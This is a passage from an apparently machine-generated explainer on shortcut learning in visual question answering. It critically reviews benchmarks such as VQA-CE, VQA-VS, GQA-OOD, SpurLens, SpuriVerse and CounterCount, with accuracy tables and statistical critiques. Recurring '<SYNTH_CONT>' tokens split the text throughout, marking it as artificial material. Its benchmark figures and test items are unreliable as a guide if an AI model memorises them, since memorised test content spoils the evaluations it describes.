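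He uses a small invented grammar to show that a feature can be informative about a label even when the label is invariant to it. Each sentence is about pizza or sushi and is positive or negative. Positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences each have probability (1 + *α*)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − *α*)/4. If *α* is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a label.

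The reverse is also possible. Take four equally common sentences:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The food was great | Positive |
| The food wasn't bad | Positive |
| The food was bad | Negative |
| The food wasn't great | Negative |

"Great" appears once with each label, so it is uninformative on its own, but replacing it with "bad" always reverses the label. Eisenstein shows that the words in his grammar are all uninformative only when *α* is zero and negation is perfectly balanced. He expects these conditions to be extremely rare in real language, so almost every word will correlate with the label, and deciding which correlations are harmful takes knowledge of the task.

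In VQA, that knowledge must include the question. In a close-up of a player, replacing the racket with a baseball bat may well change the answer to "What sport is this?", so the racket is like "amazing". Replacing it doesn't change the answer to the question about the soccer field in the background, so in that case the racket is like "pizza".

### What follows for combinations

The racket rule combines several features, so it doesn't count as a shortcut under Gardner and colleagues' principle as it stands. They argue that meaning comes from interactions between features, and some rules capture such an interaction. In the four dog and cat cases that an additive model can't fit, neither the word "dog" nor a dog in the picture predicts the answer on its own, but the two together determine it. The rule {dog, dogⱽ} → yes is therefore part of the correct solution.

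But the line between a single feature and a combination is unclear. Gardner and colleagues call their choice of simple features "somewhat arbitrary", and in one analysis they treat a verb and a preposition together as one feature. They also accept that some pairs predict the label almost perfectly without being artifacts. For example, a phrase with "of" hardly ever attaches to the verb "have".

Schwartz and Stanovsky extend the argument to combinations of words. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are labeled positive in the training data, and "very bad" and "not good" are labeled negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can memorize the pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. Context can reverse the meaning of a phrase just as it can reverse the meaning of a word, so combinations can also mislead a model.

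If applied fully, this argument would leave models nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky use the example of the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input is informative on its own, so if the pair also had to be uninformative, no model could learn the function. The dog and cat questions have the same structure, so a ban on informative combinations would rule out the only way to answer them, whether or not anyone could build such a dataset.

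The causal approach avoids this problem by testing each part of a combination separately. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of test for a model. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the prediction stays the same, while a sensitivity test makes a small change that should reverse the label. Removing the mountain should not change the answer for {what, color, snow, mountainⱽ} → white, but removing the dog should change it for {is, there, dog, dogⱽ} → yes.

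These tests require someone to edit the picture or the question and to know the correct answer after the edit. Support and confidence can't replace them, because a rule that includes a mountain irrelevant to the answer can have the same counts as a rule that includes a dog the answer depends on.

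## Testing models on questions where the rules fail

A model may ignore a rule that works well on its training data. Its answers to most questions don't show whether it does, because the rule and a sound method usually give the same answer. Dancette and colleagues therefore collected the validation questions on which the rules fail into a test called VQA-CounterExamples (VQA-CE).

### How VQA-CE sorts the questions

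They compared the mined rules' answers with the correct answer to each of the 214,354 validation questions.

| Group | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples: every matching rule is wrong | 63,298 | 29.5% |
| Easy: at least one matching rule is right | 147,681 | 68.9% |
| Unmatched: no rule applies | 3,375 | 1.6% |

A question counts as easy if at least one rule answers it correctly, even if other rules get it wrong. The question about the soccer field is a counterexample to the tennis rule, but it would still be easy if some rule about fields and grass gave "soccer". VQA-CE is therefore stricter than a collection of questions that are each an exception to some rule.

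Researchers can run this test on a model already trained on VQA v2, whereas VQA-CP requires retraining. They sort the model's validation answers by group and compute the accuracy for each group. Dancette and colleagues did this for UpDown, ViLBERT, SAN and BLOCK. SAN divides the image into a grid of patches instead of using detected objects. BLOCK uses detected objects but combines them with the question in a more complex way than UpDown does.

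| Accuracy (%) | All validation questions | Counterexamples | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier made of mined rules | 42.26 | 0.00 | 61.13 |
| Image-only model | 23.70 | 1.58 | 33.58 |
| Question-only model | 44.12 | 11.59 | 58.61 |
| SAN | 55.61 | 26.64 | 68.45 |
| UpDown | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 |
| BLOCK | 63.89 | 32.91 | 77.65 |
| ViLBERT | 67.77 | 39.24 | 80.50 |

The rule classifier scores zero on the counterexamples by construction, because none of the matching rules gives the correct answer. UpDown scores about 34%, so it can't be merely a collection of these rules. But all four models that use both the question and the image score 29 to 31 points lower on the counterexamples than on the full validation set. Dancette and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the models all exploit shortcuts, despite their different designs.

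The drop in accuracy also appears in two variations of the test. When Dancette and colleagues used COCO's object annotations instead of detected labels, UpDown scored 37.77% on the counterexamples and the question-only model scored 13.98%. On the first version of VQA, UpDown scored 62.83% overall and 31.71% on the counterexamples.

### From lower accuracy to reliance on the rules

Written out in steps, the argument from these scores is:

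1. Every mined rule that matches a counterexample gives the wrong answer.
2. The models are much less accurate on the counterexamples than on the validation set as a whole.
3. A model that used none of the rules would not lose nearly as much accuracy on these questions.
4. Therefore, the models use the rules.

The rules give wrong answers to these questions by construction, and the table shows how much accuracy the models lose on them. The weak point of this test is the assumption that the questions are not much harder for other reasons.

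The easy questions and the counterexamples do differ in other ways. Dancette and colleagues report that most yes-or-no questions are in the easy group, while questions starting with "what", "where" or "why" are mostly counterexamples. This is likely given how they sorted the questions. A yes-or-no question may match dozens of rules, and if some give "yes" and others "no", at least one is right, which puts the question in the easy group. For a question about a color or a place, all the matching rules can easily be wrong. But a model can also get about half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing, which it can't do when there are thousands of possible answers.

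An example with invented numbers shows roughly how much the mix of questions matters. Suppose a model uses no rules and correctly answers 80% of yes-or-no questions and 50% of all others, both among the counterexamples and elsewhere. If yes-or-no questions make up 38% of the validation set but only 5% of the counterexamples, the model scores 61.4% overall and 51.5% on the counterexamples. The mix of questions alone lowers its score by about ten points, a third of UpDown's loss. Even if the counterexamples included no yes-or-no questions, the model would lose only 11.4 points, so on these numbers something else must explain most of UpDown's drop.

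Rarer answers could partly explain models' lower accuracy on the counterexamples. "Yes" and "no" are the two most common answers in the validation set, but they are less frequent among the counterexamples. Dancette and colleagues argue that they haven't simply separated frequent answers from rare ones, because the five most common answers in the easy group are all among the 30 most common in the counterexamples. This is a fair reply to the claim that rarity explains the whole difference, but the counterexamples could still have rarer answers on average.

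The counterexamples may also include more questions about small or partly hidden things. If a photograph shows a tennis player in front of a soccer field, the field is probably blurred and the player sharp. A model that is poor at recognizing unclear parts of an image would get more of these questions wrong, even if it had not learned to link rackets to tennis. Annotation and detector errors would have a similar effect.

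The question-only model loses 32.5 points, more than UpDown, even though it can't use a rule that contains an object. This is further evidence that a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show what caused it. Dancette and colleagues explain that the counterexamples leave out most questions that are easy to answer from the question alone. UpDown probably answers some of those questions from the wording too, and it loses that advantage on the counterexamples whether or not it uses multimodal rules.

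### Comparing models on the same questions

Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the problem of difficulty, because both face the same hard questions. UpDown's lead over the question-only model is 18.1 points on the easy questions and 22.3 points on the counterexamples. If this lead came mainly from mined rules about objects, it should shrink where all those rules fail. It grows slightly instead, which suggests that UpDown also gets other useful information from the picture. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because removing the questions that the question-only model could answer leaves UpDown more room to do better.

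BLOCK scores 0.37 points higher than UpDown overall. It scores 0.96 points higher on the easy questions but 1.00 point lower on the counterexamples. Dancette and colleagues suggest that BLOCK's way of combining the question and the image captures shortcuts better. These opposite differences are better evidence than either model's drop, since a general difference in ability would move both scores in the same direction. With this many questions, a one-point difference is unlikely to come from the choice of questions, but it might come from variation between training runs, which Dancette and colleagues do not report.

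ViLBERT does better than UpDown on both groups, possibly because it was pretrained on captioned images. Its higher score on the counterexamples therefore can't show that it relies less on the rules. *Correlation Information Bottleneck* (2022), a later paper that proposes a method for fine-tuning pretrained vision-language models, nevertheless treats higher accuracy on the counterexamples as a sign of less shortcut learning. A model that recognizes objects better would also score higher on them.

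### Rules that always agree with a model

Dancette and colleagues also looked for individual rules that a model might be using. For each rule, they calculated how often the model gave the rule's answer on the validation questions that the rule matches. They call this rate of agreement a "correlation coefficient", but a correlation would be undefined here because a rule's answer never varies.

For 11 rules, UpDown and ViLBERT always gave the rule's answer, even on questions where it was wrong. For {sport, this, what, skateboardⱽ} → skateboarding, both models answered "skateboarding" on all 31 matching validation questions, including the four counterexamples. The question-only model never gave that answer on these questions, so the wording alone doesn't explain the other two models' answers.

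These results are more informative than the drop in accuracy because they show which wrong answer the models gave, but they come from few questions. The 11 rules match between 3 and 55 questions each, 142 in total if none overlap, and judging by the rules' confidences, only 25 of these are counterexamples. Dancette and colleagues also picked the rules from about 1.12 million for their high agreement with the models' answers. With so many candidates, some rules will agree perfectly with a model that doesn't use them.

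The probability depends heavily on the number of matches. Suppose a model uses no rules but gives the correct answer to 90% of the questions on which a rule is right. On the rule's counterexamples, it happens to give the rule's answer 20% of the time. If its answers are independent, its probability of agreeing with a rule that is right *r* times and wrong *w* times is

$$0.9^{r} \times 0.2^{w}$$

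| Rule | Right | Wrong | Chance of full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| {taken, where, toiletⱽ} → bathroom | 4 | 1 | 1 in 8 |
| {carrying, is, what, kiteⱽ} → kite | 3 | 2 | 1 in 34 |
| {sport, this, what, skateboardⱽ} → skateboarding | 27 | 4 | 1 in 11,000 |
| {doing, manⱽ, surfboardⱽ, handⱽ} → surfing | 48 | 7 | 1 in 12 million |

In a search this large, the agreement on the bathroom and kite rules is very weak evidence. The agreement on the surfing rule is much harder to attribute to chance, and coincidence is also less likely because two models agree with each rule. However, UpDown and ViLBERT trained on the same questions and use the same kind of region features, so they probably share many mistakes.

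The 20% is also a guess, and some mistakes are natural even without a rule. Someone who looked carefully at a man paddling out on a surfboard might still say "surfing". If such mistakes led the model to give the rule's answer on half the counterexamples, the chance for the surfing rule would rise to about 1 in 20,000.

Dancette and colleagues introduce the analysis as a way to find shortcuts that a model "may" exploit, but conclude that it confirms that VQA models tend to exploit them. The evidence fits the more cautious claim better. To support the stronger claim, they would need to report how often the models gave a rule's answer on its counterexamples for all the rules, not just the rules with the highest agreement.

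### Which wrong answers the models give

The same information is missing for VQA-CE as a whole. UpDown is wrong on about 66 of every 100 counterexamples, but its accuracy of 34% doesn't show how many of those wrong answers the rules predict. If the rules predict 55 of the 66, that is strong evidence that UpDown relies on them or on something very similar. If they predict only eight, and the rest are scattered over other answers, then most of the errors have another explanation.

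Before counting how many of a model's mistakes match the rules, researchers must fix which answer the rules predict for each question. A question can match many rules with different answers, so almost any plausible mistake may agree with one of them. The rule classifier's answer would be a reasonable choice. The count also needs a baseline, because a model may often answer "skateboarding" to questions about sport even when there is no skateboard. If its wrong answers are "skateboarding" far more often when the detector finds a skateboard, the object is influencing the answer.

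Researchers could measure difficulty separately using the ten human answers to each question. Scoring each person's answer against the other nine would show how much human accuracy drops on the counterexamples. A drop of five points would leave most of UpDown's drop in accuracy unexplained, whereas a drop of 20 would suggest that many of the questions are ambiguous or ask about things that are hard to see.

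Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the wrong answers on VQA-CE. The closest result covers groups of similar questions, not rules about words and objects. In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) built a test called GQA-OOD from GQA's computer-generated questions. They grouped questions by type and subject, such as questions about objects on walls. Within groups that had a few dominant answers, they separated the frequent answers (the head) from the rare ones (the tail). The validation set contains 33,882 head questions and 17,163 tail questions.

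They then measured how often a model gave a head answer when the correct answer was in the tail. LXMERT did so on 25% of these questions, and on 42% of those with the rarest correct answers. On a smaller test split, LXMERT got about half of the tail questions wrong, so if the figures are comparable, roughly half of its errors were head answers. This doesn't by itself show that LXMERT relies on frequent answers, because head answers are correct for two-thirds of the questions in the test and even unsystematic errors would often be head answers.

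For comparison, a model with what Kervadec and colleagues call perfect sight received the true objects, attributes and relations from GQA's annotations instead of a detector's output. Its accuracy was almost the same however rare the correct answer was, and it didn't confuse tail answers with head answers more often as the tail answers became rarer. Questions with rare answers therefore don't seem to require harder reasoning in GQA. The other models may instead have trouble recognizing what is in the image. If a model can't distinguish a blue rose from a red one, "red" is the more reasonable answer, because most roses in its training data were red.

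Difficulty and shortcuts may therefore be parts of the same explanation, because the model may rely on frequent combinations most when the picture is unclear. The result doesn't transfer directly to VQA-CE, however. GQA's questions come from the same annotations that the comparison model received, while people wrote the questions in VQA v2 and could ask about anything in the picture.

Kervadec and colleagues also tested whether their measure responds to a known bias. They trained UpDown once on GQA's balanced training set and once on equally large samples of the raw, unbalanced questions. Training on the unbalanced questions lowered overall accuracy only from 60.7% to 59.8%, but accuracy on the rarest answers fell from 24.6% to 18.3%. The test questions were the same, so their difficulty can't explain this drop. VQA-CE has no equivalent check using a model deliberately trained to rely more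 on the mined rules.

### A correct answer can also come from a shortcut

A model can answer questions on this kind of test correctly without relying properly on the relevant parts of the image. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, measured how often this happens on the tail questions of GQA-OOD. UpDown was right 43.72% of the time, but 27.90 of those percentage points came from answers that did not rely properly on the relevant regions. For LXMERT, it was 31.03 out of 47.09 points. Almost two-thirds of each model's correct answers therefore lacked the visual grounding that Reich and Schultz consider part of the intended solution.

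Some of these answers may still be reasonable, since a person can recognize a tennis match from the court when the player is hidden. Reich and Schultz did not test VQA-CE, but some of UpDown's 34% accuracy there may also come from other kinds of shortcuts, because the counterexamples exclude only the mined rules.

### How VQA-VS separates nine kinds of shortcut

Si and colleagues criticize VQA-CE for covering only one family of shortcuts and for selecting questions in a way that may be extreme and unrealistic. The second criticism is only partly fair, since the counterexamples are ordinary questions that make up almost 30% of the validation set. But all the matching rules fail at once on these questions, so the test can't show which kind of rule a model uses. Si and colleagues built VQA-VS ("varying shortcuts") to test different kinds of shortcuts separately.

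"Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut" merged the VQA v2 training and validation questions and divided them at random into 70% for training, 5% for validation and 25% (164,264 questions) for an in-distribution test. Nine overlapping out-of-distribution tests were drawn from that test, one for each kind of shortcut. Four kinds use only language, namely the question type, a keyword, two keywords, or the question type with a keyword. Two use only the image, either one object or a pair of objects. The other three combine an object with the question type, a keyword or both.

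To assign a question to a group, Si and colleagues had to choose its keyword and its most relevant object. They used mutual information, which here measures how much more often a word *w* and an answer *a* occur together than they would by chance:

$$MI(w, a) = \log \frac{f(w, a)}{f(w)\, f(a) / K}$$

where *f* counts examples and *K* is the total number of examples. Suppose a word occurs in 200 of 100,000 examples and an answer in 1,000. By chance they would occur together twice. If they occur together 100 times, the ratio is 50, and the mutual information is log 50. The word with the highest value becomes the question's keyword. They choose the object in the same way, from the objects that annotators marked in the picture.

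The next step is to find groups with uneven answers. For each group, Si and colleagues compute the entropy of its answers and divide it by the highest value possible for that number of answers,

$$\hat{e} = \frac{-\sum_{m} p(a_m) \log p(a_m)}{\log M}$$

where *p(aₘ)* is an answer's share of the group and *M* is the number of different answers. A value of 1 means that all answers are equally common. They keep groups below 0.9, a threshold from Kervadec and colleagues. An answer counts as rare if it has fewer than 1.2 times the average number of questions per answer in its group.

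For example, suppose a group has 100 questions: 70 with the answer "tennis", 15 with "baseball", 10 with "soccer" and 5 with "skiing". Its normalized entropy is 0.66, so it counts as imbalanced. The average is 25 questions per answer, so the limit is 30. Only "tennis" exceeds it and counts as a frequent answer. The 30 questions with other answers go into the out-of-distribution test.

### Why the combined shortcuts cost less

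UpDown scored 65.20% on the in-distribution test and lower on all nine other tests. The table lists those nine by the average size of the imbalanced groups, calculated from the counts that Si and colleagues report.

| Groups share the same | Average group size | Test questions | UpDown's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 2,832 | 23,816 | 32.43 |
| Object | 2,073 | 38,423 | 33.39 |
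| Two objects | 156 | 42,806 | 41.31 |
| Keyword | 73 | 27,730 | 45.10 |
| Question type and object | 60 | 27,484 | 46.45 |
| Question type and keyword | 30 | 17,630 | 55.29 |
| Two keywords | 24 | 14,358 | 56.06 |
| Keyword and object | 21 | 17,447 | 54.29 |
| Question type, keyword and object | 14 | 9,249 | 56.92 |

Si and colleagues conclude from the lower scores that models learn all nine kinds of shortcut. This inference has the same weakness as the argument about VQA-CE, since questions with rare answers may be harder for other reasons. The object test also includes about 79% of the questions in the question-type test, so a language prior could account for much of the low score on the object test.

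UpDown loses 33 points on the question-type test, 19 when the groups share a question type and an object, and only 8 when they also share a keyword. Group size seems to explain this pattern better than whether the shortcut is multimodal, although nine overlapping tests aren't enough to prove it. Accuracy rises almost steadily as the groups get smaller, whether or not they involve an object. The keyword test and the test for question type and object have groups of similar size, and UpDown's scores on them differ by only 1.35 points. Its scores on the two-keyword test and the test for keyword and object differ by 1.77. The smaller losses on multimodal tests don't necessarily mean that multimodal shortcuts matter less than language priors.

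Small groups could make a test easier because Si and colleagues use the test questions to decide which answers are rare, and a few questions are an unreliable guide to the training data. For example, a group of four test questions, three with the answer "brown" and one with "white", has a normalized entropy of 0.81, so "white" becomes a test item. But if the two answers were equally common in the long run, a three-to-one split would still occur half the time, and a model trained on data with that balance would have no reason to prefer "brown".

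Small groups also give a model less to learn from. Grouping the training set's 461,124 questions by question type, keyword and object produces 183,683 groups, with an average of 2.5 questions each. Grouping them by question type alone gives an average of about 7,100. The imbalanced groups are probably larger than average, but a preference based on a handful of examples will usually be weaker than one based on thousands.

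A less obvious reason is that Si and colleagues choose keywords and objects by their association with the correct answer. In the pink snow suit example, the word "snow" could mislead a model into answering "white", but "suit" is probably more strongly associated with "pink", so it would be the keyword. The question would then be grouped with other questions about suits and might not become a test item. Using more keywords and objects to define a group tends to mean that more clues in its questions favor the correct answer. This would raise scores on the combined tests even if models relied heavily on misleading combinations.

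Si and colleagues' own explanation is that models do better on a test when the training data for that shortcut are more balanced. They measure balance with the average normalized entropy of the training groups, weighted by size, and find that accuracy rises with it across the nine kinds of shortcut. This doesn't rule out an effect of group size, because small groups can look balanced by chance. For example, a group of two questions with two different answers has the maximum entropy of 1.

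LXMERT scored higher than UpDown on every test, with 36.46% for question type, 53.54% for question type and object, and 67.44% for all three together. Si and colleagues attribute this to better representations from pretraining. However, they list the publicly released LXMERT model as their source, and that model's pretraining data included the VQA v2 training questions. These questions make up about two-thirds of VQA-VS, so LXMERT may have trained on many of the test questions. Kervadec and colleagues avoided a similar problem with GQA by pretraining the model again without the overlapping examples.

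### Changing the share of shortcut examples in training

Si and colleagues also addressed the problem of difficulty more directly. For each kind of shortcut, they trained UpDown on different mixtures of head examples, whose answers are frequent in their group, and tail examples, whose answers are rare. They kept the total number of training examples constant.

As the share of head examples increased, accuracy on tail questions fell substantially for all nine kinds. Accuracy on head questions rose quickly and leveled off once head examples made up about 30% of the training data. UpDown therefore needs relatively few examples to learn the frequent answers, and training on rare answers seems to help with the frequent ones too.

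Only the training data changed, so the difficulty of the test questions can't explain the fall in tail accuracy. This fall is the best evidence from VQA-VS that the frequency of word-object combinations in training affects a model's answers. But every head example that Si and colleagues added replaced a tail example. The model therefore trained on fewer examples with rare answers, and its accuracy on those answers might have fallen even if it had learned no shortcut. Adding head examples without removing tail examples would separate these effects, because a fall in tail accuracy could then not be due to a loss of tail examples.

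## Testing models by changing what the image shows

A model can do badly on a set of counterexamples because it relies on shortcut rules or because the questions are hard. To tell which, researchers can keep the question and change only the picture. Suppose someone asks "What sport is this?" about a photograph of a soccer game, then pastes a racket onto the grass beside the players and asks again. The correct answer is still "soccer", so if the model switches from "soccer" to "tennis", the edit caused the change.

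The table shows invented results for 100 such photographs, with a pasted umbrella as a control.

| Picture | "Soccer" | "Tennis" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 | 1 | 14 |
| With an umbrella | 80 | 1 | 19 |
| With a racket | 55 | 28 | 17 |

Adding the racket to the image lowers accuracy by 30 points. Five of those points probably come from the editing itself, since adding an umbrella also lowers accuracy by five points, perhaps because the added object covers the ball or leaves a visible seam. The other 25 points are due to the racket. The wrong answers also suggest a particular rule, because "tennis" rises from 1 to 28. VQA-CE has no comparable figures.

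Asking a second question about the same pictures would show whether the rule also depends on the question's wording. If the racket doesn't change the answers to "What color is the grass?", its effect depends on the question, as in a multimodal rule.

Removing the racket from a tennis player's hand would be a poorer test. The racket is real evidence about the sport, so it wouldn't be a mistake for a model to have lower confidence in "tennis" without it.

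### Early tests with removed, swapped and absent objects

In 2020, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz removed objects from photographs and compared VQA models' answers before and after. SwapMix, a test from 2022, swaps the features of objects that are irrelevant to the question, so a model that uses only the relevant objects should give the same answer.

POPE, a test from 2023, uses unaltered photographs and yes-or-no questions about absent objects that usually accompany the ones shown. For example, the question might be "Is there a fork?" when the picture has only a plate. A wrong "yes" fits the rule {is, there, fork, plateⱽ} → yes. According to *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Ye-Bin and colleagues removed common objects from scenes in 2024, asked this kind of question about them, and found that vision-language models often answered that the objects were still there.

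### Ranking photographs by a cue

To apply POPE's idea to many objects, researchers need to know what might mislead a model about each one. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) automated this search in *SpurLens*. In one of their examples, Llama-3.2 recognized fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but only 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it was seven times as likely to report one in street scenes as in random pictures. The rule {is, there, fire, hydrant, roadⱽ} → yes would produce both results.

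The procedure for one target object has five steps:

1. GPT-4 suggests 32 objects or background elements that often appear with the target. Filters remove duplicates, parts of the target (such as a laptop's screen) and things that are hard to detect, such as sunlight.
2. OWLv2, a detector that can look for any object named in words, scores each photograph for each remaining cue. The score is its highest confidence that the cue is present, or zero if it finds nothing.
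3. For each cue, the program ranks the photographs by score and takes the top and bottom *K*. *K* is 100 for COCO and 50 for the two collections based on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs.
4. The tested model answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the target is in each photograph.
5. The program computes the gap for each cue,

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{high cue score}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{low cue score})$$

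and reports the cue with the largest gap.

Hosseini and colleagues run this procedure once on photographs that contain the target, where "yes" is correct, and once on photographs that don't, where "yes" is a hallucination. The table gives the results for COCO, averaged over target objects.

| "Yes" answers (%) | Target present, with cue | Target present, without cue | Target absent, with cue | Target absent, without cue |
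|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

All five models answered "yes" more often when the cue was present, whether or not the target was. If photographs without the cue were just harder, a model might miss more objects in them, but it would not obviously hallucinate fewer. The results with and without the target are therefore better evidence for a rule together than either is alone.

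Qwen3.5, released in 2026, had the smallest gaps on COCO but not on ImageNet. On ImageNet images that contained the target, its gap was 13.8 points, compared with 6.7 for the older Qwen2-VL. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the gaps to compare models directly, because the procedure doesn't always find the strongest cue for each model.

SpurLens compares different photographs rather than edited versions of the same photograph, so they can differ in more than the cue. A hydrant in a street scene may be larger or less hidden than one in a warehouse. Missing labels could also inflate the hallucination rates, since a street scene is more likely than a kitchen to contain a hydrant that nobody annotated. Hosseini and colleagues excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from COCO for this reason, but other objects may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

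Reporting only the largest gap also exaggerates the effect. Suppose ten cues pass the filters, none of them matters, and the model recognizes the target in 90% of photographs. With 100 photographs in each group, chance alone gives each gap a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. If the ten gaps are independent, the largest will average about 6.5 points. The recognition gaps on COCO range from 10.5 to 20.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. Hosseini and colleagues also compared the gaps with a random baseline and reported that they were statistically significant.

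Another experiment came closer to a real intervention by using outlines of the target object to drop the pieces of the image that covered it before the model processed them. With the target gone, Qwen2-VL still answered "yes" for 35.3% of the COCO photographs with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. It also answered "yes" for 5.5% of completely black images, so some of these answers don't depend on the picture. The dropped pieces may also have left a gap in the shape of the object, which could itself be a clue, but the cue still made a difference of about 20 percentage points.

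### From GPT-4o's errors to 124 correlations

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with mistakes that a model had already made rather than with a list of objects. They ran GPT-4o on four multiple-choice benchmarks and looked for errors that a misleading cue might explain. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that the weather is rainy, which fits the rule {weather, umbrellaⱽ} → rainy.

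| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| All questions in the four benchmarks | 55,911 |
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o attributed the error to a spurious correlation | 1,717 |
| Human reviewers agreed | 194 |
| At least one of three models did much worse with the cue | 124 |

For each of the 194 questions, GPT-4o wrote two short scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made ten pictures from each description, and people checked that the pictures matched. Yang and colleagues then tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max on both sets of pictures. They kept a question if at least one of these models scored 30 or more percentage points lower on the pictures with the cue.

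The final benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 original questions and 1,240 generated pictures, ten for each question, all containing its cue. The most common category is visual predominance (37.1%), in which the model answers about the most prominent thing instead of the thing asked about. The question about the soccer field behind a racket would fit this category. Another 33.1% involve objects that often appear together, such as when ski poles lead a model to say that a walking person is skiing.

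Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. For comparison, they drew 1,240 ordinary questions at random from the same benchmarks. The table shows seven of the models.

| Accuracy (%) | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.03 | 50.00 | 85.48 |
| o4-mini | 33.06 | 51.45 | 82.02 |
| GPT-4o | 15.32 | 47.02 | 82.74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.42 | 37.42 | 78.79 |
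| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.10 | 42.90 | 78.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.90 | 42.42 | 77.58 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.90 | 42.58 | 73.06 |
| Random guessing | 40.70 | 40.70 | 40.70 |

The abstract gives 37.1% as the best score on the original questions, but two open models reached 37.9%. The 37.1% is Qwen-VL-Max's score, the highest among the closed models.

The drop from 85.48% to 50.00% for o3 doesn't isolate the effect of the cues, because the ordinary questions are about other things and use the benchmarks' own pictures. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with the generated pictures that have the same correct answer but no cue. Yang and colleagues used those pictures to select questions, but they don't report the 15 models' accuracy on them. The cues would account for 35 points of the drop if o3 scored 85% on those pictures, but only ten if it scored 60%, in which case most of the drop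 would be due to harder questions or unclear pictures.

### How the selection affects SpuriVerse

The original questions are ones GPT-4o had already answered wrong, so its score of 15.32% is almost useless for estimating how often cues mislead it. The score is above zero because GPT-4o sometimes answers differently when asked the same question again.

The other models' scores on the original questions are more informative. All of them were below random guessing, so the models often preferred the same wrong options. A shared reliance on the cue would explain this, but so would wrong answers in the source benchmarks that the human reviewers missed.

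The 30-point requirement has a different problem. With only ten pictures in each group, a model needs to get just three more right without the cue than with it. Suppose the cue has no effect and a model has a 50% chance of being right on each picture. Its probability of reaching that difference is

$$P(X - Y \geq 3) = P(Z \geq 13) \approx 13.2\%$$

where *X* and *Y* are the numbers of correct answers without and with the cue, and *Z* is the number of heads in 20 coin tosses. With three models that make independent mistakes, the probability that at least one reaches it is about 35%. Around 67 of the 194 questions would then pass even if no cue mattered. If the models were right 90% of the time, only about 17 would pass.

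This calculation is rough because a model's mistakes on ten similar pictures aren't independent. The number of questions that passed, 124, is well above either estimate, so many of the cues probably matter. But some of the 124 "distinct correlations" may have passed by chance.

Yang and colleagues also used the same pictures containing the cue both to select questions and to run the final test. A question was more likely to be selected if a model happened to do badly on those ten pictures, so the reported scores of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max are probably somewhat too low. The effect should be smaller for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were not used in the selection. Testing on new pictures made from the same descriptions would remove this bias.

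The process also can't show how common such errors are. The 124 questions are about 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors, but each filter may have removed real cases. The first filter may also have let in false ones. Its prompt told GPT-4o that the error was most likely due to a spurious correlation and asked for two attributes that might explain it, which would encourage GPT-4o to find a cue whether or not there was one. Human reviewers rejected almost nine out of ten of its proposals, but there were only two reviewers, both on the research team.

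### Animals with the wrong number of legs

The earlier giraffe rule, {how, many, legs, giraffeⱽ} → 4, combines the words "how many legs" with a recognized animal, just as another rule combines "what sport" with a racket. To test such a leg-counting rule, researchers keep the animal in the picture and change its number of legs, which should change the answer.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on pictures of animals altered to have an extra leg. The models counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time on average, with GPT-4.1 at 9.52% and the other four below 1%. About 94% of the wrong answers gave the animal's usual number of legs. The models made no mistakes on a smaller set of unaltered pictures, and people counted the legs in the altered pictures almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

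The question "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't name the animal, so a question-only model has no information for choosing between "two" for a chicken and "four" for a puma. The usual answer must come from recognizing the animal in the picture, so this is a multimodal rule rather than a language prior.

The paper also includes altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, along with optical illusions and grids of shapes. Across all seven subjects, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted. The models also often failed on questions that didn't ask for a number. They correctly answered only 25.11% of yes-or-no questions about the altered pictures, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The paper reports similarly poor results for GPT-5 and Grok-4.

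### CounterCount's paired pictures

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made a larger test with newer models. They used an image generator to make an ordinary picture of a familiar subject, then asked it to change how many of one part the subject had and keep everything else the same. After manual checks, they had 554 pairs of images, such as a cat with one tail and the same cat with three, covering 379 subjects.

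They tested 14 open models and two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, mainly with multiple-choice questions.

| Accuracy (%) | Usual pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 97.5 |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6 | 49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 |

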